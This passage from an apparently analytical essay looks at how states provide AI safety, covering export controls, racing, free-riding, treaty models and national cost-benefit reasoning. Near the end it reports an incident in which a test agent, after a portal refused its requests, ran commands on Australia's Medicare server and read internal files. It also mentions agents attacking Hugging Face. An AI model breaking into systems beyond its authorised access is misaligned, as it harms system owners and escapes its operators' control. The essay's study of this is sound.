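| 12 June | Anthropic disables both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
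| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

The first to regain access to Mythos were over 100 companies and federal agencies based in the United States, according to Fortune (2026). Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for other partners, including those abroad.

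Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified lifting the ban on Fable by saying in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Lutnick also said publicly that the review would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

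The order looks like an attempt to turn safety into a club good. A way round Fable's safeguards would be as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, yet the order would have let Americans keep their access. It covered all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries. American organisations also regained access to Mythos first, and could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems while similar organisations abroad waited.

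But the nationality rule may reflect the law more than officials' preferences. Export controls regulate what foreigners receive, and the government had no existing power to recall a model from everyone. Politics may also explain the rule, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. The order may also have protected people abroad for a few weeks, if it kept the model from attackers who would have targeted them. Most importantly, the order limited who could use a finished model and did nothing to slow the building of more powerful ones. The order is better evidence that a democratic government puts its own nationals first than that it endangers foreigners to gain a lead.

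### The reply: a democratic lead is itself a global good

Defenders of racing can accept most of this and still argue that racing benefits the world. They argue that if democracies slow down, an authoritarian state will take the lead and could use AI to spy on people, coerce its neighbours and make its own rule permanent. Foreigners therefore gain from a democratic lead even if their share of the money is small. Defenders also argue that a lead gives a country time for safety, since it can stop to fix problems only if it is far ahead.

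In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies should seek a clear advantage in AI, then offer to share the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries that support the coalition. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would let the United States use some of it to get safety right.

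Whether foreigners should agree depends on how much worse an authoritarian lead would be for them. Suppose that racing raises the chance of a democratic lead from 60% to 90%, and raises everyone's risk of death from 0.1% to 0.3%. A foreigner should accept the added risk if avoiding an authoritarian lead is worth at least a 0.67% risk of death to her. Many people in Taiwan or Poland might accept it, while someone in Brazil or Nigeria might see less difference between the two leaders. If racing added 2 percentage points of risk instead of 0.2, the threshold would be 6.7%.

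The argument also holds only if the race is real and the prize is large. If the rival is far behind, or would slow down in return, racing adds danger and prevents little. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Without that advantage, an authoritarian lead is less frightening. The paper also argues that racing increases the risk of nuclear instability and makes safety research less likely to succeed. It adds that anyone who fears an adversary's decisive advantage has an equally good reason to prefer cooperation or careful deterrence. That is true only if such measures would work, for instance if the talks on AI between Washington and Beijing led to limits that each side could check.

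The claim that a lead gives a country time to work on safety has some formal support. In the simplified race model, a larger lead lets the leading team be safer, but that lead comes from skill. A country that gets ahead by cutting safety has already given up the safety it hoped to gain, and its rival may speed up in response. Companies also race each other, so being a year ahead of China does little for an American company that is a month ahead of another American company, unless the government or an agreement makes them all slow down together.

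It is also unclear whether a democratic leader would use the time well. In the first example, American voters benefit from going faster until the added risk reaches 0.15%. A leader who follows them would stop to make AI safer if the risk were above that level, but would have little reason to reduce it further to the 0.016% that would suit the world as a whole. Time spent on safety would therefore protect foreigners only from risks that Americans also consider too high.

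Finally, the leading country must remain a democracy and share what it gains. Selectorate theory gives some reason to worry about both. A government that could replace soldiers, officials and taxpayers with AI might need fewer supporters, so its winning coalition could shrink. The theory of aid predicts that the benefits will go to governments that offer concessions. Foreigners who were asked to trust an American lead in June 2026 could also point out that the US government treated allies and rivals alike when it first restricted a model for safety reasons.

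## Free-riding among states

Countries can provide too little safety even when none of them wants to beat the others, because each is tempted to free-ride on the rest.

### Ten countries and one good

Harstad's model of voters who elect reluctant negotiators builds on a simpler game, in which nobody negotiates. A country's payoff is

u = aX − (k + x)²/2

As before, a is what each unit is worth to one country, x is what that country contributes, and k is its reluctance to contribute. X is the total contribution of all countries. A country acting alone contributes a − k. An extra unit is worth na to n countries, so the globally optimal contribution is na − k.

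With ten identical countries, a = 1 and k = 0, each country acting alone contributes 1. The total is 10, and each gets 10 minus a cost of 0.5, or 9.5. At the global optimum, each contributes 10, the total is 100, and each gets 100 − 50 = 50. Every country would be more than five times as well off, but none can get there by itself. A country that gave 10 while the other nine gave 1 would get 19 − 50 = −31.

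### Why the treaty stops at three

With the same numbers, each member of a treaty among m countries contributes m, while each country outside still contributes 1.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member who leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

When a state leaves a treaty of four, it cuts its contribution from 4 to 1, and the three remaining members cut theirs from 4 to 3. The total falls by 6, so the leaver loses 6 in benefits, but it saves 7.5 in costs and gains by leaving. In a treaty of three, the leaver loses 4 and saves 4, so it has no reason to leave. Leaving becomes more tempting as the treaty grows, because the leaver still benefits from what the others provide.

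A treaty among three countries raises the total from 10 to 16, compared with an optimum of 100. Making the good more valuable doesn't allow a larger treaty. If a doubles, a country that leaves loses four times as much in benefits but also saves four times as much in costs, so the limit stays at three. The limit also doesn't depend on k or on the number of countries.

The limit of three depends on the shape of the cost and benefit curves much more than the shortfall itself does. Harstad notes that Karp and Simon found quite different numbers with other curves. If costs rose with the cube of the contribution (x³/3) instead of the square, a treaty of three would narrowly fail and the limit would be two.

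Real treaties often have far more than three members, so the model leaves something out, possibly punishment. In the model, when a member leaves, the others only trim their contributions. If the other nine members of a ten-country treaty threatened to go back to contributing 1 each, a leaver would get 9.5 instead of 81.5, and nobody would leave. The threat is hard to believe in a game played once, because carrying it out would leave the nine much worse off than continuing without the leaver, which would give them 41.5 each. Countries that deal with each other for decades may be able to make the threat more believable.

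Assuming a straight-line benefit, aX, also makes each country's best contribution independent of what the others do. If each extra unit is instead worth less than the last, a country contributes less when others contribute more. Climate economists call this leakage when one country burns less coal and others respond by burning more. In an extreme version of Harstad's model, the increase cancels the cut completely. Something similar could happen with AI if one government's strict testing rules made others feel safe enough to relax theirs.

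### A treaty between the two states that matter most

Most companies that build frontier AI systems, the most capable ones, are American or Chinese. A treaty between two states is stable in the model. But the other countries can't contain or delay frontier systems they don't build, so only two of the ten countries in the example should be able to contribute.

| | Each of the two contributes | Each of the two gets | Each of the other eight gets |
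|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Treaty between the two | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Global optimum | 10 | −30 | 20 |

Neither member wants to leave, because leaving would cut its payoff from 2 to 1.5. The treaty doubles the amount of safety but reaches only a fifth of the optimum, because its members count the benefits to two countries and ignore the other eight. Two countries out of ten is roughly realistic, since about a fifth of the world's people live in the United States or China.

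The two contributors would also refuse the global optimum even if they trusted each other completely, because it would leave each of them with −30. The other eight would have to compensate them. In moving from the treaty to the optimum, the eight would gain 128 in total and the two would lose 64, so if each of the eight paid 12, all ten countries would be better off. The compensation needn't be cash. The Netherlands and Taiwan, for example, supply equipment and chips that frontier developers depend on, which gives them something to bargain with.

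Collecting the payments is another free-rider problem, however, because each of the eight would like the other seven to pay.

### When the best or the weakest effort decides

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods don't depend on the sum of all contributions, as this section has assumed so far. Under his best-shot rule, the largest single contribution sets the amount that everyone enjoys, while under his weakest-link rule the smallest does. His classic example of the weakest link, as *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* recounts, is an island whose inhabitants build dykes against flooding. The lowest dyke determines how well the whole island is protected. Smallpox eradication was similar, because the disease could have spread again from any country that vaccination had missed.

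The same ten countries, with the same costs, behave very differently under the three rules.

| What decides the outcome | Countries acting alone | Global optimum |
|---|---|---|
| The total | Each gives 1, so the world gets 10 | Each gives 10, so the world gets 100 |
| The best effort | One gives 1 and nine give nothing, so the world gets 1 | One gives 10, so the world gets 10 |
| The weakest effort | All give the same amount, up to 1, so the world gets up to 1 | Each gives 1, so the world gets 1 |

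Under the best-effort rule, nine out of ten countries free-ride, and the one that contributes gives only a tenth of the optimal amount. It would need compensation to give more, since giving the optimal 10 would cost it 50 and bring it a benefit of only 10.

Under the weakest-effort rule, free-riding disappears, because a country that gives less than the others also reduces its own protection. But a country that expects another to give nothing has no reason to give anything itself, so mistrust can leave all ten giving nothing.

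Reluctant countries cause a different problem. If one of the ten has a k of 0.8, it will give only 0.2, and the other nine have no reason to give more. The ten together would do best if each gave 0.92. The nine could reach that level by paying the reluctant country about 0.03 each, and each would gain about 0.32 before the payment. The others therefore gain much more than they pay by helping the weakest link, provided they can identify it and check that it uses the help.

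Laboratory evidence is consistent with the theory on free-riding. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989), participants chose their contributions one after another. They free-rode least when the outcome depended on the weakest effort and most when it depended on the best effort.

Less free-riding doesn't guarantee success. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) describes an experiment in which groups had to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it lay. This uncertainty was especially damaging under the weakest-link rule, because nobody could make up for one low contribution. It had no effect on how much people contributed when contributions were added together. Non-binding pledges made beforehand improved the chances of reaching the threshold under both rules, and more so under the weakest-link rule.

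Other experiments found worse results for total contributions. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites climate games in which cooperation collapsed once players were unsure where a catastrophic threshold lay, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Players in such games usually pool their contributions, so the two findings are hard to reconcile. The disagreement matters for AI because nobody knows how capable a system must be before its developers lose control of it.

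### Sorting AI safety goods

Research findings come closest to the best-effort rule, because every laboratory can use a published method and a second discovery of it adds little. Governments are therefore strongly tempted to wait for someone else's results. The fit is imperfect because safety needs many methods and independent checks of each, so further work still adds value. Still, one willing country can contribute a great deal without anyone else's agreement, which is an advantage over the other kinds of public good.

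Containment of dangerous models is closer to the weakest-effort rule. If nine countries keep such models secure and the tenth lets one escape, all ten are exposed. A developer could also publish a model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model, and nobody could recall every copy. But containment only approximately matches Hirshleifer's dykes, because a single escape might do limited damage and countries with well-defended computer systems would suffer less from it. Extra care above the weakest level therefore still helps. For now the weakest link must be one of the few countries where developers can build such models, though that group will grow as costs fall.

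Careful countries should therefore want to share their containment methods with careless ones, including rivals, for the sake of their own voters.

The weakest-effort rule can also hide differences between democracies and autocracies. If an autocracy contains its models badly, a democracy gains less from containing its own models well and may settle for the same low standard. A comparison would then show no democratic advantage, even if the democracy had been willing to do much more.

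Countries' contributions to incident response combine in different ways. Detection follows the best-effort rule, because one country that notices a new kind of attack can warn everyone. Spare experts and computing power add up across countries. Fixing a flaw that an AI system has learned to exploit depends more on the slowest country, because attackers can keep using whichever systems remain unrepaired.

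Mengesha argues that society underinvests in this capacity because the benefits spread across many people, while the burden falls on those who must slow development, restrict a system's release, or pay for staff and equipment that are usually idle. Some will free-ride, and others will hold out for better terms. Companies also have a motive to be vague about what would make them stop, since publishing this in advance reduces their room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

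He proposes a registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans for responding to a given emergency. A public authority would check these for gaps and contradictions. It could reward good plans with access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts, and companies could forfeit a bond if they failed to act as promised. Knowing what others will do addresses the mistrust that ruins weakest-effort goods, and the pledge experiment gives some reason to think this would help. The rewards and bonds address the costs, but they require an authority that can impose them. A national government could impose them on its own companies but not on other governments, and no one else could either.

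### Large states carrying small ones

Harstad's ten countries are identical, so none bears a larger share of the burden than another. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) examines what happens when countries differ in size. Olson and Zeckhauser wanted to explain why the larger members of NATO spent a bigger share of their income on defence than the smaller ones. Europeans lived closer to the Soviet army than Americans did, so one might have expected the opposite.

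They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, with the same tastes but different sizes. Suppose a unit of defence costs 2, and the last unit is worth 12/X to Big Atlantis and 6/X to Little Atlantis, where X is the total number of units protecting both. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy 6 units and Little Atlantis 3. As allies, Big Atlantis still buys 6, and Little Atlantis buys none because another unit would be worth only 1 to it. Little Atlantis gets a third of the benefit for free, and the alliance has 6 units when it would do best with 9.

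Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledge that the imbalance is less extreme in practice, partly because the big ally becomes less willing to pay as its bill grows. The NATO figures for 1964 fit the general idea. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Britain 7.0%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across 14 members, the size of the economy and the share spent on defence had a moderate rank correlation of 0.49. The relationship held when Olson and Zeckhauser adjusted for income per person.

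Portugal was an exception. It had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but spent 7.7%, the second-highest share. It was also fighting an independence movement in Angola, and its spending on soldiers for that war counted as defence spending too. Countries contribute more when their contributions also bring them private benefits. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that an alliance may be better armed when its members have their own quarrels and ambitions than when they are in perfect harmony.

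They also found a remedy in NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots. Each member paid an agreed percentage of every extra dollar spent on these, and here the smaller members gave larger shares of their incomes than the bigger ones did. In the example, if Big Atlantis pays two-thirds of the cost of each unit and Little Atlantis pays a third, both want a total of exactly 9 units. Private benefits explain part of the NATO result, however, because the facilities stood on the territory of European members, who ended up owning them.

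An international fund for AI safety research could divide its costs in the same way. This approach would work less well for containment or restraint, where a country mainly gives up business or military advantage, because other countries can't easily reimburse a percentage of that loss. Governments would also have an incentive to understate how much they value safety so that they pay a smaller share.

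Later tests of the idea that the small exploit the great have had mixed results, according to Druschke and Nievas (2026). *The Global Democratic Deficit* uses data on more than 60 international organisations since 1920 and finds the reverse where money buys votes. At the International Monetary Fund, a given share of the votes costs the poorest fifth of countries about 26 times as much, relative to their economies, as it costs the richest fifth. Rich countries can therefore hold around 70% of the votes while paying relatively little. At the United Nations, where money doesn't buy influence in this way, richer countries do carry more of the burden.

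Selling votes gives a state a private reason to contribute, which should reduce free-riding, but the buyers may then steer the money. Druschke and Nievas found that about two-thirds of the Fund's lending went to countries aligned with the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, though they caution that this pattern does not prove cause. An AI safety body that worked like the Fund might be well financed but still neglect the countries least able to contain a dangerous system.

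### Who pays for AI safety today

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Their early budgets don't follow the NATO pattern. Britain put an initial £100 million in 2023 into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. In 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute, and Canada promised C$50 million over five years. Relative to the size of its economy, Britain would have spent more than thirty times as much per year as the United States even if it had spread its money over three years, and Canada roughly ten times as much.

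The largest country therefore had the most to protect but spent the least in proportion to its size. The budgets exaggerate this gap, because an institute's budget is only a small part of a country's safety effort. American AI companies do much of the world's safety research at their own expense, and other American agencies also work on AI risks. Both institutes have since changed their names and priorities, so the early budgets may not reflect what they spend now.

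Private benefits may explain the British figure, as they explained Portugal's. Britain wanted influence over international rules for AI, and a well-funded institute gave it expertise and access to models built by foreign companies. The institute's tests also help Americans, so by this narrow measure the United States is partly free-riding on Britain.

The clearer free-riders are probably rich countries without frontier developers. They can't slow down systems they aren't building, but they could pay for research, testing and emergency response. It is easy for them to assume that others will. It would be harsh to call poor countries free-riders, since they have more urgent uses for the money and little influence over the result.

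The comparison with NATO is also limited because NATO's large members were paying to protect small ones from an outside enemy. The states best placed to provide AI safety are also home to the companies that create most of the danger. When the United States or China pays for containment, it is partly dealing with a danger its own companies created, so small states could fairly deny that it is being generous.

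### Free-riding and racing

A free-riding state welcomes other countries' safety efforts because it benefits without paying for them. A state racing a rival worries about falling behind, and a safety measure may slow it down as well as cost money. Brazil could free-ride on AI safety without competing with anyone, and the United States and China could race even if no other country existed.

Sharing costs helps with free-riding because each country pays less for each unit of safety. It helps much less in a race, where the main fear is that the rival will cheat. Countries in a race need ways to check on each other more than they need money.

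They can also combine. In the example with two contributors, each member of the treaty gets only 0.5 more than it would by going alone. If either expected to gain a lead worth more than 0.5 by leaving, the treaty would fail, even though both had been willing to contribute rather than free-ride.

Neither problem depends on the type of government, but *a*, the benefit that a leader takes into account, may depend on it. If *a* is larger for a leader with a large winning coalition, as selectorate theory implies, she contributes more than an autocrat.

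Free-riding can then make democracies' advantage in providing safety look larger than it is. An autocrat whose small circle gains little from safety is in the position of Little Atlantis, even if his country is large. Alone, he might provide 3 units, but if a democracy is already providing 6, he provides none. Half of the resulting 6-unit gap exists only because he could rely on the democracy.

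## When a country's own interest is enough

Racing and free-riding matter less when the danger to a country's own citizens is severe enough. An AI disaster that killed most of humanity would kill most voters too. A leader with a large winning coalition could then have good reason to spend heavily on safety even without giving any weight to people abroad, who would also be protected. This is the strongest objection to the claim that democracies underprovide global safety.

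### What ordinary cost-benefit rules would support

American agencies have rules for deciding how much to spend on saving lives. They estimate what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, convert that into a value per life saved, and compare the total value of the lives a policy would save with its cost. Shulman and Thornley applied these rules to global catastrophes in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, counting only American lives.

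"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. These imply a combined risk of about 1.85% in the next decade. An average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

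Their package of precautions includes prototype vaccines, a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. The parts add up to about $320 billion over ten years, and the calculation allows for $400 billion. They assume the package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the decade, and calculate the benefit in four steps.

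1. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

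The package therefore passes, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Most of the inputs are deliberately cautious. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a discount rate of 3% and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

The size of the risk reduction is the least certain input, because nobody can measure it. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by imagining a large set of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. If the true figure were half that, the cautious estimate of the benefit would be about $323 billion, and the $400 billion package would fail a cost-benefit test.

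At most $10 billion of the package is for AI. Under the cautious assumptions, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

A president might still refuse the whole package under the cost-divided-by-W rule. The $400 billion would be enough to give each of her 80 million supporters $5,000, while on the cautious inputs the package is worth only about $1,960 to each of them. The package would have to lower the risk by about 0.26 percentage points to be worth as much to them as the money. Shulman and Thornley's best estimate is higher than that, so she might well accept. Still, spending can clearly be justified by the national interest without being in the coalition's interest.

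There is also a limit to how much spending the national interest can justify. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The United States would not benefit enough to fund it alone, since the benefit to Americans is worth only $646 billion. But the measure would save at least 5 million lives on average worldwide, about 27 times as many as in the United States, and would be worth funding even if the average life were valued at only $400,000. A country's own interest can therefore justify far more spending than governments do now, but still far less than would be best for the world.

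### How much to spend on AI alone

After earlier work on how much risk people should accept in return for growth, Jones asked in 2025 how much they should pay to reduce it. He started with Covid, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP, mostly by limiting economic activity, in response to a disease that would kill about 0.3% of people. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

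In his model, people choose how much of their income to spend on safety, and a one-time risk of extinction arrives at the end of the period. Spending should follow this rule:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, about 180 for an average American. The term η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1%, the right side is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety.

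That η is only a rough lower bound. For his full calculation, Jones assumed that spending could eliminate at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, people with ten years to prepare should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The recommended spending changes a lot with the assumptions.

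| Assumption changed | Best spending on AI safety, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Only the last row gives any weight to people not yet born. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of runs it was at least 1%, which would be roughly $300 billion a year for the United States.

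In a third of the runs, however, the best amount was zero. People should spend nothing if the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, which happens when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and WTP is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, as a share of a year's income. In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so they should spend. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product is 0.3 and they should not.

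Counting foreigners makes a large difference in that second case. The world has about 24 times as many people as the United States, so an American government that gave them all equal weight would multiply 0.3 by 24, get about 7, and spend. A purely selfish government and a perfectly impartial one both spend large sums if the risk is high, but if it is modest, the selfish one may do nothing while the impartial one still acts.

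Shulman and Thornley budget up to $10 billion for AI over a decade, and Jones's average would cost the United States more than $2 trillion a year. Most of that gap exists because they answered different questions. Shulman and Thornley priced work that people could plausibly start now, while Jones assumed a curve relating spending to risk, and nobody has evidence of its shape. It may be impossible to spend $2 trillion a year usefully on AI safety when so few people know how to do the work. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

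His model also has a single decision-maker. If China or Europe were already paying for safety, some of the removable risk would be gone, and the best American contribution would be smaller. A country's own interest may therefore justify large spending if it acts alone, but the country may still be tempted to wait for others to pay.

### The ozone precedent

The United States has paid for a global good out of national interest before. In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks radiation that causes skin cancer. CFCs cause damage worldwide, wherever they are released. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production.

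The Environmental Protection Agency estimated what the cuts would be worth to Americans, both under the treaty and if the United States made them alone. The economist Scott Barrett later used the comparison to explain why the treaty succeeded. The figures are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Benefit to Americans | Cost to Americans | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
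| All treaty members act | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

Most of the benefit came from skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century, so the totals depend heavily on how the agency valued lives far in the future. But even if it overstated the benefit tenfold, acting alone would have returned more than six dollars for every dollar spent. Sunstein (2019), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, likewise concluded that unilateral action was worthwhile for some nations, including the United States, which had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty.

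The treaty then more than doubled the American gain at no extra American cost, because other countries' cuts also protected Americans. A purely selfish government therefore had good reason to want others to join. Other countries gained too, and the ozone layer should recover by 2066, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026).

Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which the United States never ratified, and attributes part of the difference to American judgments of self-interest. Daniel Magraw replied that the comparison understates the differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis is not a reliable guide. Governments may also act for reasons that such analysis leaves out. For instance, American chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes for CFCs.

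Whether AI safety is more like protecting the ozone layer or limiting climate change depends on the safety measure. Containing dangerous models may be like replacing CFCs, since a developer can keep most of its business while it improves security. Delaying a powerful system requires a much larger sacrifice, because the country gives up the system's benefits and perhaps its lead over a rival. Countries that phased out CFCs did not have to fear that a rival would gain global dominance by continuing to make them.

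### Why governments may still not spend

Pandemic prevention shows that a country may do little even when its own interest strongly favors action. Covid killed over 1.2 million Americans and, on one estimate Shulman and Thornley cite, cost the country $16 trillion. If such a pandemic strikes about once a century, cutting the yearly risk by a fifth would be worth up to $32 billion a year to Americans alone. Congress passed a law with only about $2 billion of new spending. It dropped another $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention when it cut a larger bill down to the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022.

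One reason is that many voters doubt the risk. Shulman and Thornley point out that people find it hard to appreciate how likely and how large a global catastrophe would be. This is especially true of AI, because no AI disaster on that scale has happened and experts disagree about whether one will. A voter who puts the risk at 0.01% has no reason to want the spending Jones recommends for a risk of 1%.

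Voters also can't see the benefit. The $400 billion package would cost each American about $1,200 in taxes. If it lowers the risk of a catastrophe that decade by 0.1 percentage points, there is a 99.9% chance that it makes no difference to whether one happens, and if it did prevent one, nobody would know. Covid was different because people could see others dying, and they gave up 4% of GDP to protect themselves. Nobody could see victims of the next pandemic when Congress decided on prevention.

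Terms of office are also short. The calculation above assumes that the whole benefit arrives after ten years, by which time the president who approved the spending would have left office. She would face voters' anger over the taxes, and a successor would enjoy the safety. An autocrat who expects to rule for decades doesn't have this problem, which is one reason some democracies might do worse than some autocracies. But he may doubt the risk as much as voters do, and he has fewer critics to correct him.

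These domestic failures keep governments from protecting their own citizens, and they would remain if voters cared about foreigners as much as about themselves. Counting foreign lives might persuade someone who thinks the risk is small, because more lives are at stake. It would not persuade someone who thinks the risk is imaginary, make prevention visible or lengthen presidents' terms. A treaty wouldn't solve these problems either, but better evidence about the danger might, and so might agencies with long-term budgets that a new government can't easily cut.

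The ozone case shows that governments can sometimes overcome these obstacles. Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee that the Montreal Protocol imposed substantial short-term costs to prevent dangers that were theoretical rather than proven. The Senate had nevertheless ratified it unanimously. It helped that the EPA's estimate of the total cost was less than $100 per American, and that the only change most voters would notice was a different chemical in their refrigerators.

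### Harm that everyone shares and harm that stays abroad

The self-interest argument works for AI catastrophe, pandemics and ozone because Americans would be among the victims. Only about 4% of the people killed in a global catastrophe would be American, but if 5 billion people died, that would be about 200 million Americans. The argument depends on the absolute size of the harm at home, and a government that cares only about its own citizens will protect the other 96% as a side effect.

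A government that counts only benefits to its own citizens has little reason to prevent harm that stays abroad, however large. If an American AI system could cause a disaster that killed a million people in Indonesia and nobody in the United States, preventing it would save no American lives. Trade and alliances would supply a weaker motive. Most real harms fall between this case and one that threatens everyone equally. Shulman and Thornley assume an equal threat, but if Americans were better able than others to survive a pandemic or a famine, their national interest in prevention would be smaller than the $646 billion estimate.

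AI developers can cause harm abroad on a small scale already.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was internally testing an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models and had assigned it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent tried the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent found it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It used this access to read parts of internal files and settings, list other files, and create a small test file.

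OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records or stolen passwords. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents tabled in parliament, which show that news of the breach travelled slowly.

| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
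| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had not noticed what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling anyone in Australia. The last nine days passed inside the Australian government, where staff took a day and a half to see the email and initially rated the incident as low impact.

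OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and had treated the breach as a matter for technical staff. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

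Some things had improved by then. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training and had reported a newer breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. But companies still decided for themselves whether to report breaches. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged this to the inquiry and said they would welcome a legal duty to report them.

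Australians had little legal remedy for the breach itself. The federal police told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A prosecution would also have been difficult. Australian law forbids unauthorised access to restricted data, but the lawyer Blaine Hattie explained in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* that an AI agent cannot legally have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to attribute intent or knowledge to the company, even though the agent did something its operator had not directed.

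The government responded on 10 November by accepting 18 recommendations from an official review and announcing an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or do not notify the government quickly. Ministers are also considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The government plans to introduce the law in parliament in 2027. The law may anger the US government, which has already objected to Australian rules on social media.

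The breach is a small but fairly pure example of harm that stays abroad. No American lost anything, so an analysis that counted only American interests would have found no benefit in preventing it. The evidence is limited because a company made the mistakes, not the American government, and because the gap in the law would probably affect an American victim of a rogue agent too. But an American victim could press Congress to close the gap, while Australians could only ask their own government to regulate a company whose main operations, staff and computers were elsewhere.

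Self-interest did help Australia in one respect. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old test runs, which it had started doing after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company, in July. Without that attack, the breach might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Rules that protect foreigners as a by-product

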